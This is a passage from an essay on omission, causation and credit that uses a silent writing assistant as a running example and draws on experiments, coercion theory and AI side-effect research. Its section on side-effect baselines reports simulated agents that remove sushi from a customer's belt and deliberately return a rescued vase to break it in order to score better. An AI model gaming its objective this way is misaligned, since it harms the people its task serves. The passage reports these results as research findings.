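People answering these questions could accept or reject the word "caused", but couldn't choose the milder "allowed". Henne and his colleagues compared the two words with a memory test. They had 136 people read a longer version of the oil story, which said that Kate's not putting in the oil "allowed" the machine to break down. Participants later had to fill in that verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered some form of "cause", compared with 48% when she wasn't. The advantage of this method is that people trying to remember a word have little reason to guess what the experimenter wants them to think about causation.

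Henne (2019), in *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, questioned how much norms matter once people have the alternatives in front of them. He used pictures of a machine with a loose blue wire, a battery and a speaker. The speaker plays music when the wire isn't touching the battery, and a safety switch determines whether the wire is supposed to touch the battery. Participants chose whether the wire's not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the speaker to play music.

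In the first experiment, with 852 people, some participants saw only one picture, in which the wire hung loose and the music played. Others also saw a second picture, which showed that contact with the battery stopped the music. A further group saw a third, in which the wire was loose but no music played. With one or two pictures, people chose "causes" somewhat more often if the wire was supposed to be touching the battery. With all three, Henne found no effect of whether the wire was supposed to be touching it.

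Two pictures still don't show whether a loose wire guarantees music, so in the next experiment, with 557 people, Henne told one group that it did. The other group saw that the wire could be loose without music playing, and learned that music was impossible while the wire touched the battery. The norm now had no detectable effect in either group. People chose "causes" more often when a loose wire guaranteed music, and "allows" more often when it didn't. Henne reports the same pattern among 533 people who considered a football video game in which a goalkeeper doesn't lunge for the ball and the other player scores.

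He concludes that norms affect the choice of word mainly by affecting which possibilities people think about. This is plausible, but the norm effects in the first experiment were small, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Also, a person who picked "allows" over "causes" might have accepted both.

Still, this result gives a fairly definite prediction about the assistant. The equation S = G × (1 − I) permits three combinations of silence or interference with satisfaction or dissatisfaction:

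- The assistant is silent and the user is satisfied.
- The assistant is silent and the user is dissatisfied, because the work went badly.
- The assistant interferes and the user is dissatisfied.

The fourth combination, interference with satisfaction, is impossible. Henne's participants preferred "allows" for this pattern. But if people assume the work went well, the second combination is also ruled out, silence guarantees satisfaction, and the pattern becomes the one for "causes". So the user's friends might say that the assistant allowed the satisfaction if they think about the difficulty of the report, and caused it if they think only about the interruptions.

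### Imagining the interruption

What an interruption would have done depends on which interruption one imagines. The assistant could have underlined a single typo or opened twenty windows, and perhaps only the windows would have ruined the afternoon. Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, in *Marbles in Inaction*, call this the underspecification problem. It is worse for omissions than for actions, because there is usually one obvious way to imagine an action not happening, but many ways to imagine an omitted action happening.

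Their solution extends the counterfactual simulation model, a theory of how people arrive at causal judgments. According to this model, people replay a scene in their minds with the candidate cause changed. The strength of their judgment is the probability they give to a different result:

causal rating = P(the outcome would have been different | what actually happened, do(the change))

The "do" marks an intervention. For an omission, the calculation goes as follows:

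1. Imagine many ways in which the missing event might have happened. If ball A stood still and never hit ball B, vary when A could have started moving, in which direction and how fast.
2. Discard the attempts in which A still misses B.
3. Find the share of the remaining attempts in which the outcome changes. This share is the predicted rating.

If 60 out of 100 imagined interruptions would have spoiled the user's mood, for example, the assistant's silence gets a rating of 0.6.

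Expectations affect the first step. If people know that a player wants to block a marble, they imagine a well-aimed shot with a small error instead of a random one. To test this, Stephan and colleagues showed 476 people an animation in which marble A never moved and marble B either went through a gate or missed it. One group knew nothing more. A second had already watched four clips in which A hit B, always with the opposite outcome to the one they were about to see. A third read that the marbles belonged to two players, Andy and Ben, and that Andy wanted either to help or to hinder Ben's marble. Some participants rated whether B went through (or missed) "because" A didn't hit it. Others estimated what would have happened if A had hit it.

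As the model predicted, ratings were higher when B went through the gate than when it missed. A collision can easily knock a ball off course but is unlikely to send it through a narrow gate. Ratings were also higher when people had expectations about what A would do. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average causal ratings, but this overstates how well the model did, because there were only six averages to predict and the model could assume different amounts of error in different conditions.

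The second experiment removed the uncertainty. A wall could be in only two places, in front of the gate or well away from it, and a ball always headed for the gate. Some of the 65 participants saw the wall stay away and the ball go through. This is about as close as an experiment has come to testing an outcome that occurred because nothing got in the way. These participants gave an average rating of 87.5 out of 100 to the statement that the ball went through because the wall didn't move. Those who saw the wall stay in front of the gate and block the ball gave the corresponding statement a similar average rating of 89.0.

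Nobody had told the participants that the wall was supposed to move, so the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people accept only abnormal omissions. It doesn't count against Beebee, though, since the question used the word "because", which she accepts for omissions.

Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, report three experiments in which the layout of a physical scene and people's expectations both affected their judgments. They propose that expectations change which alternatives people consider, and that people call an omission more causal the surer they are that the outcome would have been different without it. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, applies the general approach to how people understand both physical and social situations.

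Normality plays a different role here than in Halpern and Hitchcock's account. People imagine that the missing event took place, however unlikely it was, and normality affects only the form they imagine it taking. An assistant that never interrupts anyone could therefore get a high rating for its silence if an interruption would have done damage. However, an assistant with a reputation for tactful, useful suggestions would get a lower rating than one with a reputation for clumsy ones, because people would imagine a less harmful interruption.

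The calculation also doesn't narrow down the candidate omissions. Stephan and colleagues treat the choice between omissions as a separate problem. In their example, a driver called Billy passes an injured motorist without stopping, and the Queen of England doesn't stop either. They cite earlier work by Pascale Willemsen, a co-author, for the idea that causal judgments depend on expectations. People expect Billy to stop, but they don't expect it of the Queen. The simulation could rate each of the forty silent programs on the user's computer, but something else would have to select the ones worth rating.

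### Good outcomes and AI systems

The evidence on credit for good outcomes is much thinner than the evidence on harm. Nearly all the stories about people end with a breakdown, a collision or some other annoyance. The marbles, the music and the video-game goal are exceptions, but participants judged only what had caused or allowed these outcomes, or why they had happened, and were not asked whether anyone deserved praise. In the case most like the assistant's, Andy means to block Ben's marble but forgets to flick his own, and Ben's goes through. Ben gets what he wanted because Andy did nothing, but Andy wasn't paying attention, so the case isn't evidence about credit for deliberately holding back.

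Henne describes an "omission effect", in which people tend to judge actions to be more causal than omissions with the same outcome. If the effect extends to credit, people will give more credit to an assistant that recovers a lost draft than to one whose silence mattered just as much.

Whether the findings about norms extend to credit depends on what explains them. Bebb and Beebee describe a theory by the psychologist Mark Alicke and colleagues that people exaggerate the professor's control over what happened because they want to blame the professor. When the outcome is a satisfied user, people have nothing to blame anyone for, so this theory gives no obvious reason to expect the same effect. The simulation model has no term for whether an outcome is good or bad, so it should apply equally to both.

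Experiments on how people judge AI systems are also about harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts. In one of their studies, with 159 people in the final analysis, the AI's developer either ran security tests and ignored the alarming results or didn't run the tests. People gave the developer similar ratings for causation and blame in both versions. This suggests omitting a precaution can seem as bad as disregarding a warning. But the study doesn't cleanly compare acts with omissions, because the developer released the system in both versions, and the user told the AI to hack the accounts in one version but only to make money in the other.

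Their other results show how people divide responsibility between an AI and its user. When the user specified both the goal and the hacking, people gave the user an average causal rating of 82 out of 100 and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI got 80 and the user 51. If people judge good outcomes the same way, they would give more credit to an assistant that decides for itself to keep quiet than to one that the user has muted.

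People also rated an AI lower than a human in the same role. They rated an AI 56 for giving a human full instructions for hacking, and a human 82 for giving the instructions. They rated a human 84 for carrying out the instructions, and an AI 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous. If so, people might give an assistant less credit than a considerate colleague for the same restraint, though these studies didn't test judgments of restraint.

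### The relation or the word

Even if it were certain that people call a rule-breaker's omission a cause and an innocent person's omission irrelevant, philosophers would still disagree about whether this shows anything about causation itself. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that led to it, and that nobody had the right to call just one of them the cause. Lewis said he had nothing to say about how people pick out some causes over others, because he wanted to know what made something a cause at all. Henne quotes a similar point from Bernstein, that studies of norms can't reveal what, at the most basic level of reality, makes rain but not the Queen a cause of a plant's death.

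Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard are drawn to a different view, that what the word "causation" applies to depends partly on how people use it, and that people take norms into account when they use it. On this view, the survey results are evidence about causation, and philosophers who disagree need to explain why ordinary judgments go wrong.

Bebb and Beebee examine two such explanations. The first is that the psychological process behind the judgments is faulty. A desire to blame could distort people's judgment, and the philosopher David Rose has evidence that beliefs such as "the Earth is alive" affect what people say about causes in inanimate nature. But identifying the process people use doesn't show that it is faulty. Rose considers the influence of morality on causal judgments a defect, while Livengood and Sytsma think that responsibility is part of the ordinary meaning of "cause". Bebb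 and Beebee observe that the arguments on this point are mostly philosophical rather than experimental.

The second explanation is the pragmatic reply, that people leave some true causes unmentioned. Bebb and Beebee say that most experiments aren't designed to test this, because the usual questions don't separate what people believe from what they think is appropriate to say. The drivers story separates the two a little better than most, since calling Greta's not braking "one of the causes" doesn't imply that it was the most important one. The memory test avoids asking for an opinion. But Henne and his colleagues allow that it may show only that two concepts are linked in people's minds, which is compatible with several theories of what "cause" means.

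Henne and his colleagues also tested Beebee's claim that people who call omissions causes are confusing causation with explanation. They asked 148 students either whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown or whether the machine broke down because of it, and gave them a short test of how much they tend to check their first answers. On a scale from 1 to 14, the averages were 10.7 for causing and 10.6 for explaining, and students who did better on the test were no less willing to call the omission a cause. The researchers expected careful thinkers to avoid the confusion if there was one, but they admit that a negative result is weak evidence. Careful people could also share the confusion if it comes from the way everyone learns the word "cause".

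Bebb and Beebee don't say whether the ordinary concept of causation includes norms, but they note that some purposes require a concept that doesn't. For instance, someone who judges actions by their consequences has to work out what an action's consequences were before deciding whether it was right.

Halpern and Hitchcock mention that their analysis of the pen case works only because people can apply the department's rule about pens without first knowing who caused the problem. If the rule had been "don't cause problems", people would have had to settle who caused the problem before they could say who broke the rule. The same difficulty arises for an assistant whose only instruction is to cause good states, because what it is supposed to do depends on what counts as causing them.

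## Choosing the default for an assistant

Anyone who uses normality to decide what an assistant caused needs a source for the default. Halpern and Hitchcock mention several, including habits, rules, proper functioning, the state in which a system started and the way it behaves when nothing disturbs it. They don't choose between them, because they want a framework that can represent any choice. A designer who wants to give an assistant credit has to choose, and these sources give different defaults for the same uneventful afternoon.

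Three assistants illustrate the disagreement. The quiet assistant has never interrupted anyone. The interrupter speaks up most afternoons but didn't today. The user has told the checker to interrupt if it sees an error and otherwise to keep quiet. In each case the user writes a good report in peace and is satisfied, and an interruption would have spoiled the afternoon. On another day, the checker sees an error but keeps quiet. The user doesn't notice the error, finishes in a good mood, and would have been upset to hear about it.

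### Six sources

The verdicts below on whether the assistant's silence contributed to the user's satisfaction use the test from the previous discussion of normality. Under that test, the silence contributed only if interrupting would have been at least as normal as staying silent.

| Source of the default | Quiet assistant | Interrupter | Checker, no error | Checker, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
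| Its own habits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habits of similar assistants | Depends on the others | Depends on the others | Depends on the others | Depends on the others |
| What it ought to do | No | No | No | Yes |
| Its design | No | Yes, if interrupting is a feature | No | Yes |
| The starting state | No | No | No | No |
| The undisturbed course of the user's work | No | No | No | No |

An assistant's own habits are the easiest source for the default, because a log of past sessions records them. But with this default, an assistant that usually interrupts gets credit for one quiet afternoon, while one that is usually quiet gets none for hundreds. McGrath's proposal has the same fault. Also, a newly installed assistant has no habits from which to set a default.

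If the default is what similar assistants usually do, credit depends on other companies' products. Suppose most writing assistants interrupt every ten minutes. All three assistants then get credit for not interrupting, but they lose it if their competitors stop interrupting, even though they haven't changed. The designer also has to decide which assistants count as similar, because a silent program is unusual among AI assistants but typical of distraction-free writing tools.

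Halpern and Hitchcock describe a default as an assumption that further information can overturn. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can assume that Tweety flies, but must drop the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Someone who knows only that a program is an AI assistant might assume that it interrupts people, then drop the assumption on learning that it runs in a silent mode. The more narrowly the kind of assistant is described, the closer the default comes to what this assistant actually does, and an assistant gets no credit for merely matching its default.

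In the interrupter's case, it is better to base the default on what an assistant ought to do. If assistants shouldn't disturb people without a good reason, the interrupter gets no credit for behaving properly one day in five. An assistant can still earn credit for staying silent when speaking would have been just as proper, for example when it had a useful but optional tip.

The checker's bad day, when it didn't mention an error, is a problem for this source of defaults. The checker should have spoken, so interrupting was more normal than keeping quiet, and its silence counts as a cause of the user's good mood. That causal claim seems right, since the user is happy only because nobody mentioned the error, but it is a terrible reason to give the checker credit. Changing the default to remove this credit would hide the real mistake, which is rewarding satisfaction that would disappear if the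 user discovered the error.

An assistant's design gives a norm of proper functioning, like the norms for hearts and car engines. Using that norm as the default has the odd result of giving an assistant credit for malfunctioning. If two assistants stay silent all afternoon and the user is satisfied, the one designed to interrupt counts as contributing to that satisfaction because its silence was a malfunction, while the one designed to stay quiet counts as contributing nothing.

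If the default is the starting state, every later change is a departure from it. At noon the page was blank and nobody was interrupting. The good work that followed was a change but the assistants' continued silence was not, so only the user gets credit for the afternoon. This at least restores the credit that a competent user lost when good work counted as normal. Jonathan Livengood suggested a similar treatment of a fire in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. He thought the match might be the primary cause even there, because the match changes while the oxygen is simply present. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the starting time. If the interrupter is pestering the user at that time, its falling silent later is a change and can earn credit.

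The undisturbed course of events is a more flexible version of the same idea. In Newton's physics, a body that nothing acts on keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line, so its default is motion rather than a fixed state. Similarly, a user halfway through a report will keep writing it if nothing disturbs them, so silence is part of the undisturbed course whichever assistant is running. But this assumes that the system is the user alone. If it also includes the interrupter, its undisturbed course includes the interruptions, and the verdict is the same as the one from habit.

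### When norms conflict

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish two senses of "normal". Something is normal in the descriptive sense if it is at or near the statistical average, and in the prescriptive sense if it conforms to a rule, such as a moral principle, a law, a company's policy on sick notes or a standard for how an engine should run. They think people often substitute one sense for the other, because people are poor at statistics and find it easier to reason about how others ought to behave.

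Treating what is common as correct can lead to mistakes. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if this were correct because most people do it. Similarly, staff in an office where every assistant interrupts could come to think that a good assistant interrupts, and then regard a silent one as defective or unusually considerate.

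Norms can also conflict over a single act. Suppose company policy requires the checker to announce a security update at three o'clock, but the user has asked for silence, and the checker keeps quiet. Interrupting would have been more normal under the policy but less normal under the request. If a modeller follows Halpern and Hitchcock and leaves the two worlds incomparable, the silence is not a cause of the user's satisfaction, so the checker gets no credit for it. Under McGrath's rule, the silence is a cause and the checker gets credit, because the rule requires only one standard in force that makes the interruption normal.

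One way to settle such conflicts is to ask what the causal judgment is for. Halpern and Hitchcock cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's suggestion that these judgments identify dependences that also hold in other situations. A designer deciding what the assistant should do tomorrow wants that kind of information. This user will still work better without interruptions tomorrow, but the interrupter who was quiet today may not be quiet again. This is a reason to give habit little weight when assigning credit, although habit may matter a good deal to someone explaining why today was unusually pleasant.

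### The unreliable neighbour

Livengood also asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a variation on the neglected garden. The homeowner asks a neighbour to water her flowers, although everyone knows he is unreliable and nobody expects him to do it. The flowers die. Does his unreliability make him less of a cause? If it does, can people escape moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence?

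Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour is just as blameworthy as a reliable one would be, but that people may see him as less of a cause because they will hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing him. They add that finding the right ordering for this case requires both experiments and an analysis of the norms.

The pen experiments give some reason to doubt the hunch, since participants rated habitual pen-takers as more of a cause than occasional ones. But those experiments were about actions, whereas the unreliable neighbour does nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock's explanation also depends on the homeowner having had a choice. If the neighbour was the only person left in the street that week, she had no one else to ask, so there is little reason to shift any causal responsibility to her.

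A reputation can change what someone causes by changing what other people do. A homeowner who knows her neighbour's reputation may ask her sister to look in as well. If the sister waters the flowers whenever he forgets, their survival no longer depends on him, and the equation for it changes. If nobody reacts to his reputation, the equation stays the same, and only people's readiness to call his omission a cause can change.

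The interrupter's bad reputation increases its share in a good outcome, much as the unreliable neighbour's may reduce his share in a bad one. But that reputation can also lead users to mute the interrupter, and it then loses credit because their satisfaction doesn't depend on its silence at all.

### Norms that mention causing

Under the rule "don't cause problems", which Halpern and Hitchcock warned about, any first guess about who caused the problem in the pen case would be self-confirming. If people assume that the professor caused it, then he broke the rule, which makes him the better candidate for the cause. They could start with the administrator and confirm that guess just as easily.

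"Cause good states" is worse, because no answer about the assistant's silence confirms itself. Suppose this instruction is the only norm that applies to the assistant:

1. Assume that the silence caused the satisfaction. Then keeping quiet obeyed the norm, and interrupting would have broken it, because the user would have been dissatisfied. Interrupting was therefore less normal than keeping quiet, so by the normality test the silence was not a cause.
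2. Assume instead that the silence did not cause the satisfaction. Then the assistant caused nothing good by keeping quiet, and it would have caused nothing good by interrupting. Neither option obeyed the norm, so they were equally normal, and by the normality test the silence was a cause.

Each assumption leads to its own denial. The instruction therefore can't supply the default by which anyone judges whether the assistant has followed it.

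A designer can avoid the circularity by adding a norm that doesn't mention causing, such as "don't interrupt people while they are writing". Anyone can check whether the assistant complied without first deciding what it caused. The verdict is then stable, but the assistant gets no credit because its silence was normal. The norm "the user should end up satisfied" leads to the same verdict, since it makes the actual afternoon more normal than the spoiled one.

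Another solution is to read "cause" in the instruction as mere dependence, which can be determined from the equation without any ordering. The assistant's silence then counts as compliance, but so does the silence of every other program that could have interrupted.

### Threats, offers and holding back

Philosophers of coercion have worked on a closely related problem since Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply with a demand, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline, a hypothetical situation to compare the result with. Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which could mean either what usually happens or what morality requires.

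According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, a proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. A robber who proposes to hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables is making a threat, because she would normally keep them and come to no harm. A salesman who proposes to provide a holiday only if the customer pays is making an offer, because customers don't normally get free holidays. In both cases, what usually happens is also what ought to happen.

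What usually happens and what ought to happen can give different defaults, as an example from Nozick shows. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task now. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, since a slave who refused would only get the beating he would have got anyway. But morality requires that nobody beat him at all, so the proposal is a threat compared with what ought to happen.

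Suppose the slave performs the task and the owner keeps his word. The owner's restraint has benefited the slave compared with the usual course of events, but not compared with the morally required one, because the owner only refrained for one morning from something he should never have done. The interrupter's quiet afternoon has the same structure, though the stakes are trivial. It did the user a favour compared with its usual behaviour, but not compared with decent behaviour. If its maker started charging a monthly fee for silence, the user could reasonably regard the fee as a threat, even though paying it would make their afternoons better than usual.

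When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, which has no beatings, so the proposal is a threat. Recipients don't always prefer the moral baseline, however. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Nozick assumes that morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so according to the paper, Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

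As a rule for credit, this works well for the interrupter. Users would rather have an assistant that leaves them alone, so it earns no credit for an afternoon without interruptions. The rule works badly for an assistant that has been writing a student's homework and then declines. The student prefers the usual arrangement, so the assistant's restraint counts as making the student worse off. Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences should decide in every case, even when the two baselines agree. The Stanford entry objects that people can want almost anything. Workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, but an employer who proposes to fire those who shirk isn't coercing them. Under Gorr's proposal, a user who would like the assistant to write the whole report could likewise complain that its silence left them worse off.

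Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is still the standard starting point, uses a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener notes that critics call such moralised views circular, because if we must know what is wrongful to identify coercion, we can't use coercion to explain why something is wrongful. The same objection applies to credit, since we can't base an assistant's duties on what it gets credit for if those duties already determine the credit.

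Harry Frankfurt thought the expected course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline, according to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is instead what would happen without the agent's intervention. David Zimmerman used a similar comparison for an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. The offer improves the worker's position, but Zimmerman calls it coercive if the employer has been preventing the worker from building a boat, because without that interference the worker could have left.

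If we subtract a silent assistant, the user still writes the same report with the same pleasure, so the silence has neither helped nor harmed the user. The answer is different if the assistant has blocked a better tool, as it is for the employer who prevents the boat.

### Baselines for side effects

AI researchers adopted baselines of this kind to stop agents from doing damage on the way to a goal. A robot that carries a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase even if nobody thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its usual reward at each step and subtract a penalty:

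total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. One way to measure the distance from the baseline state is to count the states the agent could have reached from it but can no longer reach. The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the choice of measure, and the paper compares three baselines.

The starting state is the natural choice if only the agent changes its surroundings, because keeping that state within reach prevents irreversible damage. When other people are around, this baseline can lead the agent to interfere with what they do. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 and mostly left the dish alone. With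 a starting-state baseline and either of two measures that account for the size of a change, it scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An assistant with this penalty might try to stop a user from sending a finished report.

The inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, removes that incentive. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty when it happens. But this baseline creates a new problem when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation from the baseline. With several of the measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call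 this offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline prevents offsetting by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But an action can have delayed effects. A vase placed on a conveyor belt is still intact a moment later, so detecting the damage requires simulating both situations forward, with the agent idle in each, and checking whether the vase breaks in only one.

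These baselines give very different results if a designer awards credit by subtracting the value of the baseline from the value of what happened. Let the value be the user's satisfaction, which is 0 at noon and 1 at the end of the day. A starting-state baseline gives a silent assistant 1 − 0 = 1, which is credit for everything the user did, because the subtraction assigns every improvement since noon to the assistant. With either form of inaction as the baseline, the silent assistant gets 1 − 1 = 0. The starting state also gives silence no credit when it serves as the default for what is normal, because the silence was no change.

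*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides numbers that show the size of this mistake. The paper sets the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, including what they would go on to achieve by themselves. In its toy example, this baseline is about 7.8, with about 4.1 from the good state people had already reached and about 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An idle agent would get 0 by this standard, but a comparison with the starting state would credit it with the 3.7.

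Krakovna and colleagues use their baselines only for penalties. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, also use stepwise inaction to reward an agent for helping. Their simulation comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a target, and nobody tells it to protect vats or rescue people. It learns values for many randomly generated goals and uses them to estimate how an action would change another person's prospects:

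helping reward = average over the random goals of (value to the other person if the agent acts − value to that person if it does nothing)

Doing nothing makes the two terms identical, so it always scores 0. In a version where reaching the trapped person required a detour, an agent with only the task reward and a side-effect penalty never rescued anyone. With the helping reward added, it rescued the person 99.8% of the time. The simulation is small, but it shows that an agent can learn to help without credit for restraint. The agent doesn't need that credit to avoid harm either, because the reward is negative when an action leaves the other person worse off. An assistant choosing between 0 for silence and a negative score for a harmful interruption will stay silent.

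Using inaction as the baseline causes trouble when doing nothing is the wrong thing to do. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline but see no general way to define such a policy for every task. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand each decision back to a human. Its baseline is an agent that always does so. In the car example, the human would then be driving, which is a more sensible comparison than a crash.

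The checker's score on its bad day depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means keeping quiet at each step, the checker's silence about the error scores 0, the same as the quiet assistant's silence on a good day. If it means that the user never had the checker, the score can be different, because a user who relies on a checker may skip proofreading they would otherwise have done. Without the checker, they would have found the error, so if the value includes the quality of the report, the checker's silence left them worse off than having no assistant.

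Breaking a promise to water a plant can do harm in the same way, because without the promise the owner would have asked someone else. The quiet assistant made no promise and gave the user no reason to skip anything, so by this comparison its silence is worth exactly 0, even if the user's afternoon went well.

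## Allowing, refraining and seeing to it that something happens

Every silent assistant scores 0 when measured against doing nothing at each step, whatever the reason for its silence. An assistant that crashed at noon was inactive, since it could not have interrupted anyone. An assistant that sorted files all afternoon, and could have interrupted but never considered it, allowed the user's satisfaction, because it didn't prevent something it could have prevented. An assistant that drafted a suggestion, judged that it would disturb the user and withheld it also allowed the satisfaction, but by choice, so it refrained. The user's afternoon was the same in all three cases, so a designer who wants to credit only the assistant that refrained has to look at the assistant as well as the outcome.

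### Making and allowing

McGrath argues that a person can cause an outcome and still have allowed it rather than made it happen. In McGrath's example, Harry is a bodyguard whose job is to protect Dick from flying stones. Harry could catch a stone that is heading for Dick, but he doesn't. If omissions can be causes at all, his omission is a cause of Dick's injury, yet Harry allowed the injury rather than inflicting it.

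The difference doesn't lie in whether the person acted, either. Suppose a woman is having her tenth heart attack, and her husband signs a do-not-resuscitate order. Signing is an act, but he allows her to die. The philosopher Philippa Foot's view can explain this case because it counts removing an obstacle, as well as standing by, as allowing. But if making and allowing exclude each other, her view implies that someone who blows up a dam merely allows the villagers below to drown.

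McGrath therefore defines the two separately and lets them overlap:

- An agent makes an outcome occur if and only if the agent causes it by connection, through an unbroken chain like the one between a push and a fall.
- An agent allows an outcome to occur if and only if the agent causes it by omission or by disconnection, which means stopping something that would have prevented the outcome.

The bomber both makes the drownings happen and allows them, because a chain of events runs from the explosion to the drownings and the explosion also removes the dam that held back the water. McGrath compares making and allowing to "ahead" and "behind", which differ in meaning but apply to the same things on a round planet, where you can reach whatever is ahead of you by turning around and walking far enough. Even an ordinary shooting counts as both, because the bullet stops the breathing that was keeping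 the victim alive. She concludes that almost every making of moral interest is also an allowing. The reverse isn't true, because no chain of events connects an omission to an outcome, so an assistant that stays silent can only allow.

On this account, allowing is a kind of causing, so an assistant that "merely allowed" the user's satisfaction still caused it. That fits badly with McGrath's other proposal, that an omission is a cause only if the missing event would have been a normal way to prevent the outcome. If an assistant was built to be quiet and always has been, its silence doesn't meet that condition. It would follow that the assistant didn't even allow the user's satisfaction, although it could have ended it with one pop-up. This case is a good reason to amend McGrath's account. She assumes, partly for simplicity, that all allowings are causes, and says she could easily amend the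 account if this proved wrong.

McGrath also argues that the distinction has no moral weight of its own. Suppose Jim must press a red or a green button to avoid being electrocuted. In one version, the red button earns him $10 and drops a stone on Harry, while the green button does nothing else. In the other, a stone is already falling toward Harry, the green button raises a screen to protect him, and the red button only earns Jim $10. Jim presses red in both versions, and the stone bruises Harry. She thinks Jim behaves no worse when he makes the stone fall than when he allows it to hit Harry.

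If credit works the same way, an assistant deserves as much credit for withholding a harmful pop-up as for sending a helpful one, other things being equal. They seldom are, since keeping quiet usually takes less effort. McGrath suggests that differences in motive, sacrifice and effort explain many of the cases where making seems worse than allowing. If so, those differences would be better grounds for credit than how the agent caused the outcome.

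### Omitting on purpose

An intentional act is usually one that an intention caused. In *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, Shepherd looks for a similar condition for omissions. This is difficult if omissions are absences and absences have no causes.

Carolina Sartorio proposed in 2009 that one omission can cause another. In her example, she sees a child drowning, thinks about jumping in, and chooses to eat an ice cream instead. On her view, she fails to jump in because she omitted to form an intention to jump in, and her intention not to jump in does not cause the failure. She holds that the failure is intentional because her omission to form the intention was itself intentional.

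Shepherd objects that this only raises the same question about the mental omission, which isn't intentional just because the agent considered the matter. When he watches basketball, he often wonders whether to get a beer from the fridge and gets distracted before deciding. He hasn't formed an intention to get the beer, but he didn't intentionally omit to form one. By the same reasoning, an assistant that runs out of time while still evaluating a suggestion hasn't intentionally withheld it.

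Shepherd's own condition is that an intention not to act must dispose the agent not to act, by changing the agent's beliefs, plans and motivation. For example, Kevin usually wakes his wife from her nap at two o'clock, but one day he decides not to and goes jogging. His decision meets the condition if it leaves him inclined to reject the idea of waking her should the idea come up, even if the decision doesn't cause the jog or anything else at two o'clock. The condition doesn't require an absence to cause anything or to have a cause, so Beebee could accept it. An assistant that decides at noon to hold its suggestions until five could meet the condition even if it spends the afternoon sorting files.

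Whether an agent brings about an outcome intentionally also depends on what the agent intended. Suppose a man deliberately comes home without milk to annoy his spouse, who turns out to be pleased. Shepherd says he didn't please her intentionally. Likewise, if an assistant deliberately keeps quiet to save computing power and this happens to satisfy the user, the assistant didn't satisfy the user intentionally.

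### The logic of seeing to it

Logicians have made some of these distinctions precise with the phrase "sees to it that", or "stit" for short. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, pictures time as a tree with a single past and many possible futures. Each complete path through the tree is a history. An agent's options at a given moment divide the histories still possible into groups, and choosing an option rules out every group but one. The choice usually leaves several histories open, because other agents and chance also affect what happens.

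Belnap and Michael Perloff's version looks back from an outcome to an earlier choice that guaranteed it. Another version, which Belnap credits to John Horty and, before him, Franz von Kutschera, considers the moment of choice itself. In *The deliberative stit* (1995), Horty and Belnap give roughly these conditions for an agent to see to it that A:

- A is true in every history compatible with the agent's choice.
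- A is false in some other history that was possible at that moment.

To see to it that A, an agent must make a choice that guarantees A, and A must not already have been settled. As Belnap points out, a person who bandages an injured man sees to the bandaging but not to the injury, which was already settled.

To refrain from seeing to it that A is to see to it that one does not see to it that A, or in symbols:

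[agent stit: not [agent stit: A]]

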